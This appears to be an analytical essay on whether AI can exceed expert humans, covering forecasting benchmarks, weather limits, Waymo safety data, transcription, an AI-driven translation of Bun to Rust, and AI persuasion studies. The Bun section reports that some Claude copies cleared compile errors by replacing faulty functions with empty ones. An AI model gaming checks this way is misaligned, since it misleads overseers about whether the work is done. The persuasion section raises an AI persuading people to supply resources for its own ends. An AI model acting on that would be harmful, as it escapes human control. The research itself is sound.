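The football percentage looks small partly because of how they measured it. Even a model that ignored which teams were playing was off by 14.5 points. In terms of squared error, the simple model explained about 11 per cent of the variation in margins and the market about 16 per cent, so the market explained about half as much again as the model. The film results are better evidence for a low ceiling, because the simple model explained 87 per cent of the variation and the market 88 per cent.

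In August 2026, Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten to Daniel Reeves, who had used the study to argue that AI forecasters will level off near the best humans. Alexander's main objection is that sport is designed to be unpredictable. Leagues cap salaries and share out new players to keep teams evenly matched, because few people would watch a contest if they already knew the winner.

Goel and colleagues anticipated this and repeated the comparison for games between a winning team and a losing one. The market's advantage remained small. But a team counted as winning if it had won nine of its last 16 games, so the teams in many of these games were still fairly evenly matched.

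Alexander also compares Brier scores. The football market beat a forecaster who always says 50 per cent by about 0.04. The professional forecasters employed by Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose questions are mostly about world affairs, beat that same forecaster by about 0.13. They have therefore already removed about three times as much uncertainty as one would think possible from the sports figures.

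That is a good reason not to apply a limit from football to geopolitics, but it is weak evidence about skill. Alexander's example of an easy question is whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. Anyone who reads a newspaper can beat a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent by about 0.24 on that question. The professionals' average score would be about 0.12, and anywhere from almost none to most of that could be avoidable.

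### Alexander's three anchors

To estimate the ceiling, Alexander uses a scale on which Metaculus's professionals score about 35 and a perfect forecaster would score 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, scores 40 to 50. He makes three guesses about how far the best possible AI would exceed the best humans, each based on a gap measured elsewhere. To show what the scores mean, he imagines a market of strong forecasters that gives an event a 50 per cent chance. The last column gives the average probability the AI would assign to the event in cases where it happens.

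| Gap that the AI's lead is assumed to match | AI's score | AI's average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety over professional forecasters | 65 | 56% |
| The best chess play over top grandmasters | 85 | 62% |

An average of 54 per cent can reflect much larger disagreements with the market. Suppose the AI's probabilities are accurate, and it assigns a 64 per cent chance to half of these events and a 36 per cent chance to the other half. The first half then accounts for 64 per cent of the events that happen, so the AI's average forecast for those events is 0.64² + 0.36², or about 54 per cent. An average of 62 per cent would correspond to forecasts of about 75 and 25 per cent. A trader who pays 50 cents for contracts worth 64 cents on average earns 28 per cent per bet, an enormous edge by the standards of financial markets. Even the lowest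 anchor would be worth a great deal to anyone who could bet on it before the price moved.

The arithmetic behind the first anchor is correct. Lowering the Brier score on such questions from 0.25 to 0.23 reduces the typical error by about 4 per cent, which is within the range that Goel and colleagues found. But there is no particular reason to expect an AI's lead over people to match a betting market's lead over a three-variable formula.

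The second anchor depends on Samotsvety's own account of its record, which Alexander describes as something of an advertisement. One of his reviewers thought 40 was a more realistic score for the team than 50. If so, the team leads the professionals by 5 points instead of 15, and adding that lead to its score gives a ceiling of 45 instead of 65.

The third anchor has the same weakness and a more serious one. Alexander estimates that top grandmasters are about three pawns short of the best possible play, and that this is three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then adds three times Samotsvety's lead. The three-pawn figure is uncertain, since elite players lose blitz games to a bot that starts without a knight but could probably beat it in slow games.

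The larger problem is extrapolating from chess to forecasting. Everything needed for perfect play is visible on the board, so a grandmaster's shortfall is a failure of calculation. A forecaster also lacks information, some of which may not exist yet. Chess would be the same game whether wars and elections were mostly chance or a good enough analyst could foresee them. Handicap matches suggest that experts can be much further from the optimum than they think, but they cannot be used to estimate the gap in forecasting. Alexander presents all three anchors as rough guesses and puts the probability that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70 per cent.

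### ForecastBench and the market price

A more direct test is whether AI forecasters stop improving when they reach the human level. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters, and the trend pointed to parity in late 2026. In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity. The leading system, from the start-up Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall.

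Half of the benchmark's questions come from databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics. Programs have an advantage on these questions because they can look up a lot of data quickly. The other half come from prediction markets and often concern one-off events, which the institute considers a better test of judgment. AI systems matched the superforecasters on the database questions in May. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above them on the market questions.

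Good Judgment, a company that sells human superforecasts, disputed the comparison. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the company objected that the human forecasts all dated from July 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. It also pointed out that forecasters see the market price when they answer a market question. One model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so the model may have done little forecasting of its own.

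Dominus then checked how much each forecaster added to the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 0.083 on 57 questions where the market scored 0.100 (lower is better). Cassi had a slightly larger lead over the market on a different set of questions. Neither lead is statistically significant after a correction for running 527 tests, although other people had singled out both forecasters before Dominus ran the analysis. If the leads are real, the market price was not the ceiling, but most AI entries would have done better by copying it.

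### Metaculus's professionals and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by having people and programs answer the same questions in the same season. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one and those of the ten best bots into another, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero means equal accuracy. The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

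| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals have won every time, but neither of their 2026 leads is statistically significant. Individually, the professionals did better than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. This is partly because combining bots improves their forecasts. According to Metaculus, the best bot alone scored −4.5 in spring, while groups of two to ten bots scored about −2. Adding weaker bots eventually made the forecasts worse, and in summer a team of all 274 scored −12.

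In September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. No AI had won before. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winner, which beat systems from four start-ups with more than $15 million in combined funding. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions all close within four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, compares the cup to an exhibition match.

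AI forecasters are already cheaper and faster than human ones. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, according to the Hindustan Times, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Even if the two were equally accurate on every question, a government could use AI to get thousands of forecasts that it would never have commissioned from people.

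### Whether Narayanan and Kapoor were right

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, and it is not yet clear whether they are right. AI has caught up with strong human teams on short-term questions, sooner than many people expected. It would have to clearly pass them to prove the prediction wrong, and it has not done so.

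Two nearly level tournaments in a row are consistent with a ceiling at the human level, but also with AI being partway through overtaking people, and the tournaments are too small to tell which is happening. In spring 2026 the two teams answered 99 common questions, and the confidence interval that Metaculus reports implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. By the formula used for poker, an edge of 2 points per question would need about 330 questions, or more than three tournaments of that size, to reach twice the typical effect of luck. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass its professionals by the middle of 2027.

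The tests are also an imperfect check on the prediction, because they mix geopolitics with questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. The best human forecasters now use AI for research, and a tie is hard to interpret if their tools include the AI they are competing against.

Some of the current systems' failings look easy to fix. The forecaster at Telling the Future says that the agents sometimes cannot read web pages that people can, and concludes that they are not close to their ceiling. The agents can also collect information that hardly any human would look for. One agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files to answer a single question. Such searches can lower even the irreducible error, because they add information to the forecast.

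The record is worse or missing for other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse. The institute's experts think current systems are still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Forecasts over decades are almost untested because testing them means waiting decades for the results.

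More skilled forecasters can also see further ahead. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Nobody knows whether an even better forecaster could extend this range by as much again.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

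For the weather, physics provides an estimate of the limit that does not depend on how good today's forecasters are. A forecast starts from a measured state of the atmosphere and calculates what follows. The measurements are never exact, and the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors grow until the forecast is no better than a guess based on the season.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and others. In an early computer model of the atmosphere, errors doubled every five days. Halving the initial error would then always extend the forecast by another five days, so the doubling alone would not create a fixed limit.

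In 1969 Edward Lorenz, who gave the "butterfly effect" its name, argued that finer measurements can extend weather forecasts only up to a limit, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones. As an invented example, if the first improvement in measurement added four days to the forecast and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach eight days. Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere, so it is useful for illustrating the argument but less reliable for estimating the actual limit.

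Later estimates are only a little longer. A 2019 study found that reducing today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. If errors always doubled in five days, the same improvement would add more than 16 days to the existing range. In other experiments, researchers ran a detailed model twice from almost identical starting states and treated one run as the real weather. The runs had diverged completely after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

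#### A test with a machine-learning model

Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, a neural network that learned to predict the weather from records for 1979 to 2015. They looked for starting states that would have produced better forecasts for 2020:

1. They ran GraphCast from the recorded state of the atmosphere and compared its forecast with what happened.
2. They calculated how a small change to each part of the starting state would have altered the error, which is quick with a neural network.
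3. They adjusted the starting state to reduce the error and ran the forecast again, up to 100 times.
4. They repeated this for longer and longer forecasts, beginning with two days.

Adjusting the starting states cut the average squared error at ten days by 86 per cent. All 732 forecasts improved by at least 77 per cent. In a smaller set optimised over 32 days, forecasts of large-scale air pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard and still had some skill at 33 days.

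No forecaster could have done this at the time, because each adjustment required knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that such starting states exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in advance.

Many of the adjustments also seem to have compensated for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to a different network, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, about four days into the forecast. The next task is therefore to separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model. A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), adjusts the model and the starting state separately, and uses Pangu-Weather to decide which changes to the starting state to accept.

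The version of GraphCast in the 2025 test also divides the world into cells one degree across, about 110 kilometres at the equator, so it cannot represent the storms and clouds in which Lorenz expected errors to grow fastest. The experiment therefore suggests that large weather patterns may be predictable for longer than two weeks, but it does not refute his argument. For now, the estimate of two to three weeks stands, and greater intelligence would not extend it without much better measurements.

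Meteorologists can estimate their ceiling by rerunning a model of the atmosphere with one small change, but nobody can rerun an election year. The closest substitute so far is a Forecasting Research Institute project, described in Astral Codex Ten, that asks AI systems to forecast games of Freeciv, a free imitation of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it as often as they like. They can then count how often each outcome follows from the same position and calculate the lowest Brier score that any forecaster who saw that position could expect.

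## Driving, transcription and other practical skills

Nobody can calculate the best possible forecast of an election, but the best possible result is easier to establish for some practical tasks, and people often come close to it. Competent adults also drive cars and transcribe speech with so few mistakes that there seems to be little room for improvement. That impression depends partly on whether one counts their successes or their failures.

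### Short routes and Rubik's cubes

The travelling salesman problem can be impractical for a computer to solve in the worst case, yet people draw good routes through a few points by eye. MacGregor and Ormerod (1996), in *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*, gave people maps of 10 and 20 points. Later volunteers who worked on the same maps drew routes that were on average 2.7 per cent longer than the shortest one for 10 points and 8.2 per cent longer for 20.

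People looking for the shortest round trip through 20 points can't compare all the possibilities, because there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ of them. *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* reports solution times that grew roughly in proportion to the number of points, for up to 120 points. The outline of the map probably helps. A shortest route never crosses itself, so it visits the outermost points in their order around the outline, and the solver only has to decide where to fit in the others. MacGregor and Ormerod tested the idea that difficulty depends on how many points lie inside the outline.

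The ceiling argument holds for ten points, since a perfect route would be only 2.6 per cent shorter than the routes people choose. With twenty points, people's shortfall is three times as large, while computers find routes very close to the optimum even for nearly two million cities.

The Rubik's Cube has an exact ceiling. *God's Number is 20* describes a proof, completed in 2010, that 20 moves are always enough, where a move is any turn of one face. The cube has about 43 quintillion positions. The researchers split them into 2.2 billion sets and used symmetry to discard all but 56 million. They also saved work by looking for any solution of 20 moves or fewer instead of the shortest. The average shortest solution takes about 17.7 moves, based on their estimates of how many positions require each number of moves.

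People can get close to this if they have time to think. Wong Chong Wen set the record average over three attempts in March 2026, at 19.33 moves, with solutions of 18, 19 and 21, according to Guinness World Records' *Fewest average moves to complete a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube*. The 21-move solution was certainly not the shortest possible. The record also overstates how well a typical expert does, because it is the best of many attempts.

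Contestants who race for speed use far more moves. The usual method takes about 57, according to cuberoot.me's *3x3 Speedcubing*, though recent record solves took between 27 and 45 (counting a turn of the middle layer as one move). The fastest solve took 2.51 seconds, on 6 October 2026, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to solve a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube*. basilio.dev's *Learning from the Pros* examined thousands of expert solves and found very few that combined few moves with very fast turning. One of the record holders turned the cube 14.6 times a second. At that speed, an 18-move solution would take about 1.2 seconds, roughly half the current record, but the contestant would have to find it during the 15 seconds allowed for inspection.

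Grace is right that a machine can hardly solve Rubik's Cubes more reliably than an expert, but it can solve them in fewer moves and much less time.

### Driving

In 2022 American police recorded about 3.3 crashed vehicles for every million miles driven, according to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. At that rate, 99.997 per cent of ten-mile trips end without a police-reported crash. Measured by the share of trips they complete safely, drivers appear to have almost reached the ceiling.

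By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash rate with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same places. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
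| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

At these rates, replacing the human driver raises the share of ten-mile trips without an injury crash from 99.996 to 99.999 per cent. This small difference adds up over a lifetime. Someone who drove 600,000 miles on these streets at the human rate would expect to be in 2.3 injury crashes and would have a 10 per cent chance of avoiding them all. At Waymo's rate, the same person would expect 0.4 crashes and have a 67 per cent chance of avoiding them all.

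The figure for serious injuries is based on three crashes; human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85 to 99 per cent. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles are too few to compare deaths separately.

#### How Waymo built the human benchmark

The human figures come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates and leaves out motorways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crashes are more frequent in dense parts of a city.

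Waymo counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, because an average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and counting it once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because a federal study estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The other rows of the table lack this correction, which probably favours the human drivers.

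The comparison cannot adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. None of the cities gets much snow. The comparison excludes crashes that a Waymo car contributed to without any contact, because police records also leave out vehicles that contributed in this way.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and it publishes the data for others to check. Peer-reviewed journals have published earlier versions. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports driverless crashes, so it does not need mileage data. Like Waymo's studies, it finds that junction crashes and single-vehicle crashes have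 fallen most, but its method cannot show how often driverless cars crash. It also cites an early Waymo study, covering 7.1 million miles, in which injury crashes were 80 per cent below the human rate and police-reported crashes were 55 per cent below it, so the advantage may be smaller for minor collisions.

#### Average drivers and good ones

The ceiling argument is about skilled people, whereas Waymo's benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. The company would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. They would match Waymo only if their rate of injury crashes were less than a fifth of the average driver's.

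*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking. These figures imply that drivers of the newest cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers in general, so better cars explain only a little of Waymo's lead. The figures do not separate careful drivers from careless ones.

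The crashes that remain suggest where the ceiling might be. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, 96 per cent fewer than the benchmark of 404. It had 88 front-to-rear collisions, only 48 per cent fewer than the benchmark of 169, and these make up nearly half of its total. Presumably, in many of them another driver ran into the back of the Waymo car, which it could do little to prevent. A perfect driver would still have some crashes among ordinary drivers, and would have fewer if the other cars were driven perfectly too.

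### The arithmetic of reliability

Driving is a long series of small decisions, and an error in any of them can cause a crash. If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

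Raising the success rate on each step from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, a gain of only 0.09 percentage points, increases the chance of finishing 1,000 steps without an error from 37 to 90 per cent. An agent can then attempt a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

This gain is easy to overlook in a test of single steps. A worker who succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of getting a perfect score on a 1,000-question test.

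The formula underestimates reliability on tasks where somebody can correct mistakes. If a reviewer catches nine errors in ten, a worker with a success rate of 99.9 per cent becomes as reliable as one with 99.99 per cent and no reviewer. Organisations have long used proofreaders and checklists in this way, which lets fallible people complete long projects. If a mistake does little harm and doesn't spoil the next step, the extra 0.09 percentage points are worth very little, and the ceiling argument is sound.

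### Transcribing speech

Transcription is a test of the argument in which the measured ceiling comes partly from the measurement. The standard score is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the reference transcript

People also write the reference transcript, and they sometimes mishear. If the reference has 2 per cent of the words wrong, a flawless transcriber would have a measured error rate of 2 per cent, and one who got another 3 per cent wrong would score about 5 per cent. Errors in the reference would therefore make improvement appear to stop at 2 per cent.

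In 2016 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached "human parity" in transcribing telephone conversations, meaning that it matched a commercial transcription service on two sets of recordings. On Switchboard, a collection of calls between strangers, the service's transcribers got 5.9 per cent of the words wrong, and the system did about as well. On calls between friends and relatives, which are harder to follow, both got about 11 per cent wrong.

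The human error rates depended on how carefully people worked. The following year, IBM researchers reported that their best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1 per cent on Switchboard and 6.8 per cent on the harder calls. So the human level that the first system had supposedly reached on the harder calls was well short of what people could do. Microsoft's next system also reached 5.1 per cent on Switchboard, and by 2021 IBM had a system at about 4.3 per cent.

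This is close to the rate at which careful transcribers disagree. In an earlier study of similar telephone speech, careful transcribers differed on 4.1 to 4.5 per cent of the words, and those who worked quickly differed on 9.6 per cent. Much of the disagreement concerns mumbled or half-finished words. An error rate below the careful transcribers' level of disagreement may mean only that a system has learned the habits of the people who wrote the reference transcript. Measuring any real room for improvement would require a better reference, such as one that the speakers themselves had corrected.

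Some errors also matter more than others. Microsoft's system often confused "uh", a hesitation, with "uh-huh", which signals agreement. Each of these mistakes counts as one wrong word, the same as a misspelt name or a missing "not".

People and machines both make few mistakes that matter when they transcribe clear speech, so there is little room for improvement in quality. Programs do less well in a noisy room where several people talk at once. But software needs only a few minutes to transcribe an hour of speech, while a typist commonly needs about four hours. Software can therefore transcribe 10,000 hours of recordings that their owner would probably never have paid people to transcribe in full.

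### Translating a program in eleven days

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, is a much larger example of the same effect. It consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. Many of its crashes came from memory-management mistakes that another language, Rust, automatically detects or prevents. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had Anthropic's Claude translate the whole program to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He was the only engineer supervising the work.

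Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing rules for the translation, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for errors in it and a fourth corrected them. The reviewing copies saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume the code was wrong. When the new program first failed to compile, with about 16,000 errors, the copies divided these among themselves in the same way.

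At first, some copies overwrote each other's work, and others removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner usually changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. He accepted the translation once it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks.

The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of original code. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. If he is right, Claude finished in about a thirty-third of the time. At $200,000 each, the engineers would have cost $600,000, so the saving in money was proportionally smaller than the saving in time.

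Sumner has an interest in these claims because he created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells access to Claude. The task also suited the method unusually well, because the old program specified exactly what the new one should do and the tests worked with either language, advantages that a team designing something new would not have.

The translation's quality had little room to surpass human work, because the aim was a program that behaved exactly like the old one, and a careful human team could have come close to that. Claude's version introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig version performed a necessary action inside a check, and Rust, by design, left the whole check out of the finished program, including the action.

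The work was done only because it could be done faster. A year without new features or security fixes was unacceptable, and Sumner says that without the gain in speed the team would have kept repairing the memory faults one at a time.

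## Persuasion

Claude translated Bun using code, computing power and instructions that people had given it. An AI that wanted other resources could try to persuade people to provide them. If it could change minds far better than people can, it would need little else, because its listeners could supply votes, money and labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that an AI could convince people to act on its behalf before it could act on its own. But if skilled humans are close to the ceiling on persuasion, an AI would gain little more this way than a gifted politician or salesman does.

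An AI might persuade better than the best humans and still influence people only slightly. It might also influence them a lot, but only until someone argues back. There is now fairly clear experimental evidence about who persuades better, but much weaker evidence about whether the effect persists when the stakes are high and others argue the opposite side.

### Why the ceiling might be low

The listener limits what a persuader can achieve. Many voters settled on a party long ago, distrust strangers who want something from them, and also hear from the other side. American election campaigns face all these obstacles, and field experiments can measure a campaign's effect by comparing voters it contacted with similar voters it left alone. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 40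 such experiments and estimated that contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. The average effect across the paper's nine new experiments was also zero.

PoliSciData summarises two exceptions. Campaigns can win people over when the opposing candidate holds unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spends heavily on finding persuadable voters. Contacting people long before election day also has an effect when researchers measure it immediately, but that effect tends to fade.

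An average effect of zero can still leave canvassers room to improve, at least in deciding whom to talk to. In a briefing on their research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the organisation Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters its canvassers could persuade. In one state, choosing voters this way gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing them by polls, experience and intuition.

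### Single messages and conversations

The first large tests of AI persuasion suggested that persuasiveness would soon level off. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and tested them on 25,982 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but returns diminished sharply, and the best models barely outperformed models a tenth of their size. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, so a model that already does both has little to gain from being larger.

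Conversation raised the limit on how far models could shift opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model for about nine minutes. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points, or 41 per cent, further in conversation than with a 200-word message. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

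Training scale still mattered only modestly. Ten times as much computing power would add an estimated 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much would add 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Giving the models personal information about the listener, which many people fear will make AI propaganda irresistible, added less than one point. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

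Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated that an AI using the best combination of everything they had tried would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. In 2026 a newer set of models averaged 13.9 points in similar conversations. The issues and questions were different, so the comparison is loose, but there is no sign of a sudden jump in persuasiveness.

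### Debaters and canvassers

None of this shows how well a skilled person would have done. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI.

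The debaters could choose their issues, research them beforehand and win bonuses of £1,000, but the AI still moved opinions 6 points further than they did. In a second experiment, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, reviewed their results and saw what it would have written at key moments. The researchers also tested an AI slowed to the debaters' pace.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
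|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 0 |

Coached debaters therefore did as well as an AI that wrote as little and as slowly as they did. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one about 12. Across all groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. So the debaters may have been close to the ceiling for someone who types 55 words every minute and a half, but an AI at full speed can go well above that ceiling.

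The number of claims may not be the whole explanation. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI tried to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Forbidding the AI to use facts clearly reduced its effect. Telling it to be brief roughly halved the length of its replies but did not clearly reduce the effect. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss from brevity, but it suggests that providing some evidence matters more than providing a lot of it.

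Within each group, the human persuaders differed little from one another, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points in their individual effects. Like draws between grandmasters, this shows only that they were well matched. The AI's lead over the debaters was more than eight times that standard deviation.

The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the AI moved them by 5.9 points more. A final experiment tested them on fundraising. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

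### Large ratios and small effects

By that measure, the AI was more than three times as effective as the professionals. In absolute terms, its lead was 14.7 pence per person, or about £225 across the 1,528 people who talked to it.

The ratio is also much less certain than the lead, because it rises steeply as the canvassers' effect approaches zero. Their true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. With the AI's lead fixed at 14.7 pence, the AI would be 11 times as effective as the canvassers at the low end of that range and 2.3 times as effective at the high end.

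In September 2026, the researchers asked the participants for their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversations. The table shows the effects on people who answered both times.

| | Immediately | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |
| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Ratio | 1.8 | 4.8 |

The AI's absolute advantage shrank by almost three-quarters. Its relative advantage grew, but the later ratio means little because the humans' remaining effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the donation follow-up, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much of it people donated.

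Whether an AI's relative or absolute advantage matters more depends on the setting. If a canvasser wins over one voter in 1,000 and an AI wins over three, the AI is three times as good, but it changes the result only if the election is extremely close. But a charity can approach as many people as it likes, so tripling its income from each conversation would matter a great deal.

Nobody knows whether the ratio would hold for larger sums. AppcoUK raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Persuading someone to give up part of an unexpected pound is a different task from persuading them to donate that much, and canvassers usually work face to face.

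### From opinions to actions

To get people to do something for it, an AI needs more than their agreement. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

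The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, while mixing all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

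Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. The AI was largely prompting sympathisers to do something easy that they had not got round to. This could be politically valuable, since campaigns also need their supporters to turn out, but it is much less than persuading opponents to help.

Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on experiments before three national elections. Chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten. About one in 25 American participants changed their stated voting intention, as did about one in ten in Canada and Poland. A third of the American effect remained after a month. The researchers did not observe actual votes.

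These results conflict less with the zero average for campaigns than they first appear to. The field experiments measured voters' choices in general elections, usually after brief, unsolicited contact. The AI experiments paid participants for their attention, and most measured their opinions right after the conversation. Early campaign contact also has an effect when researchers measure it immediately, and that effect also fades.

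### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The best argument for it is that people with a lot to lose protect themselves in ways that eloquence does not overcome. If a stranger asks for their savings, they can wait a week, check the story or ask a relative, and a cleverer stranger faces the same obstacles.

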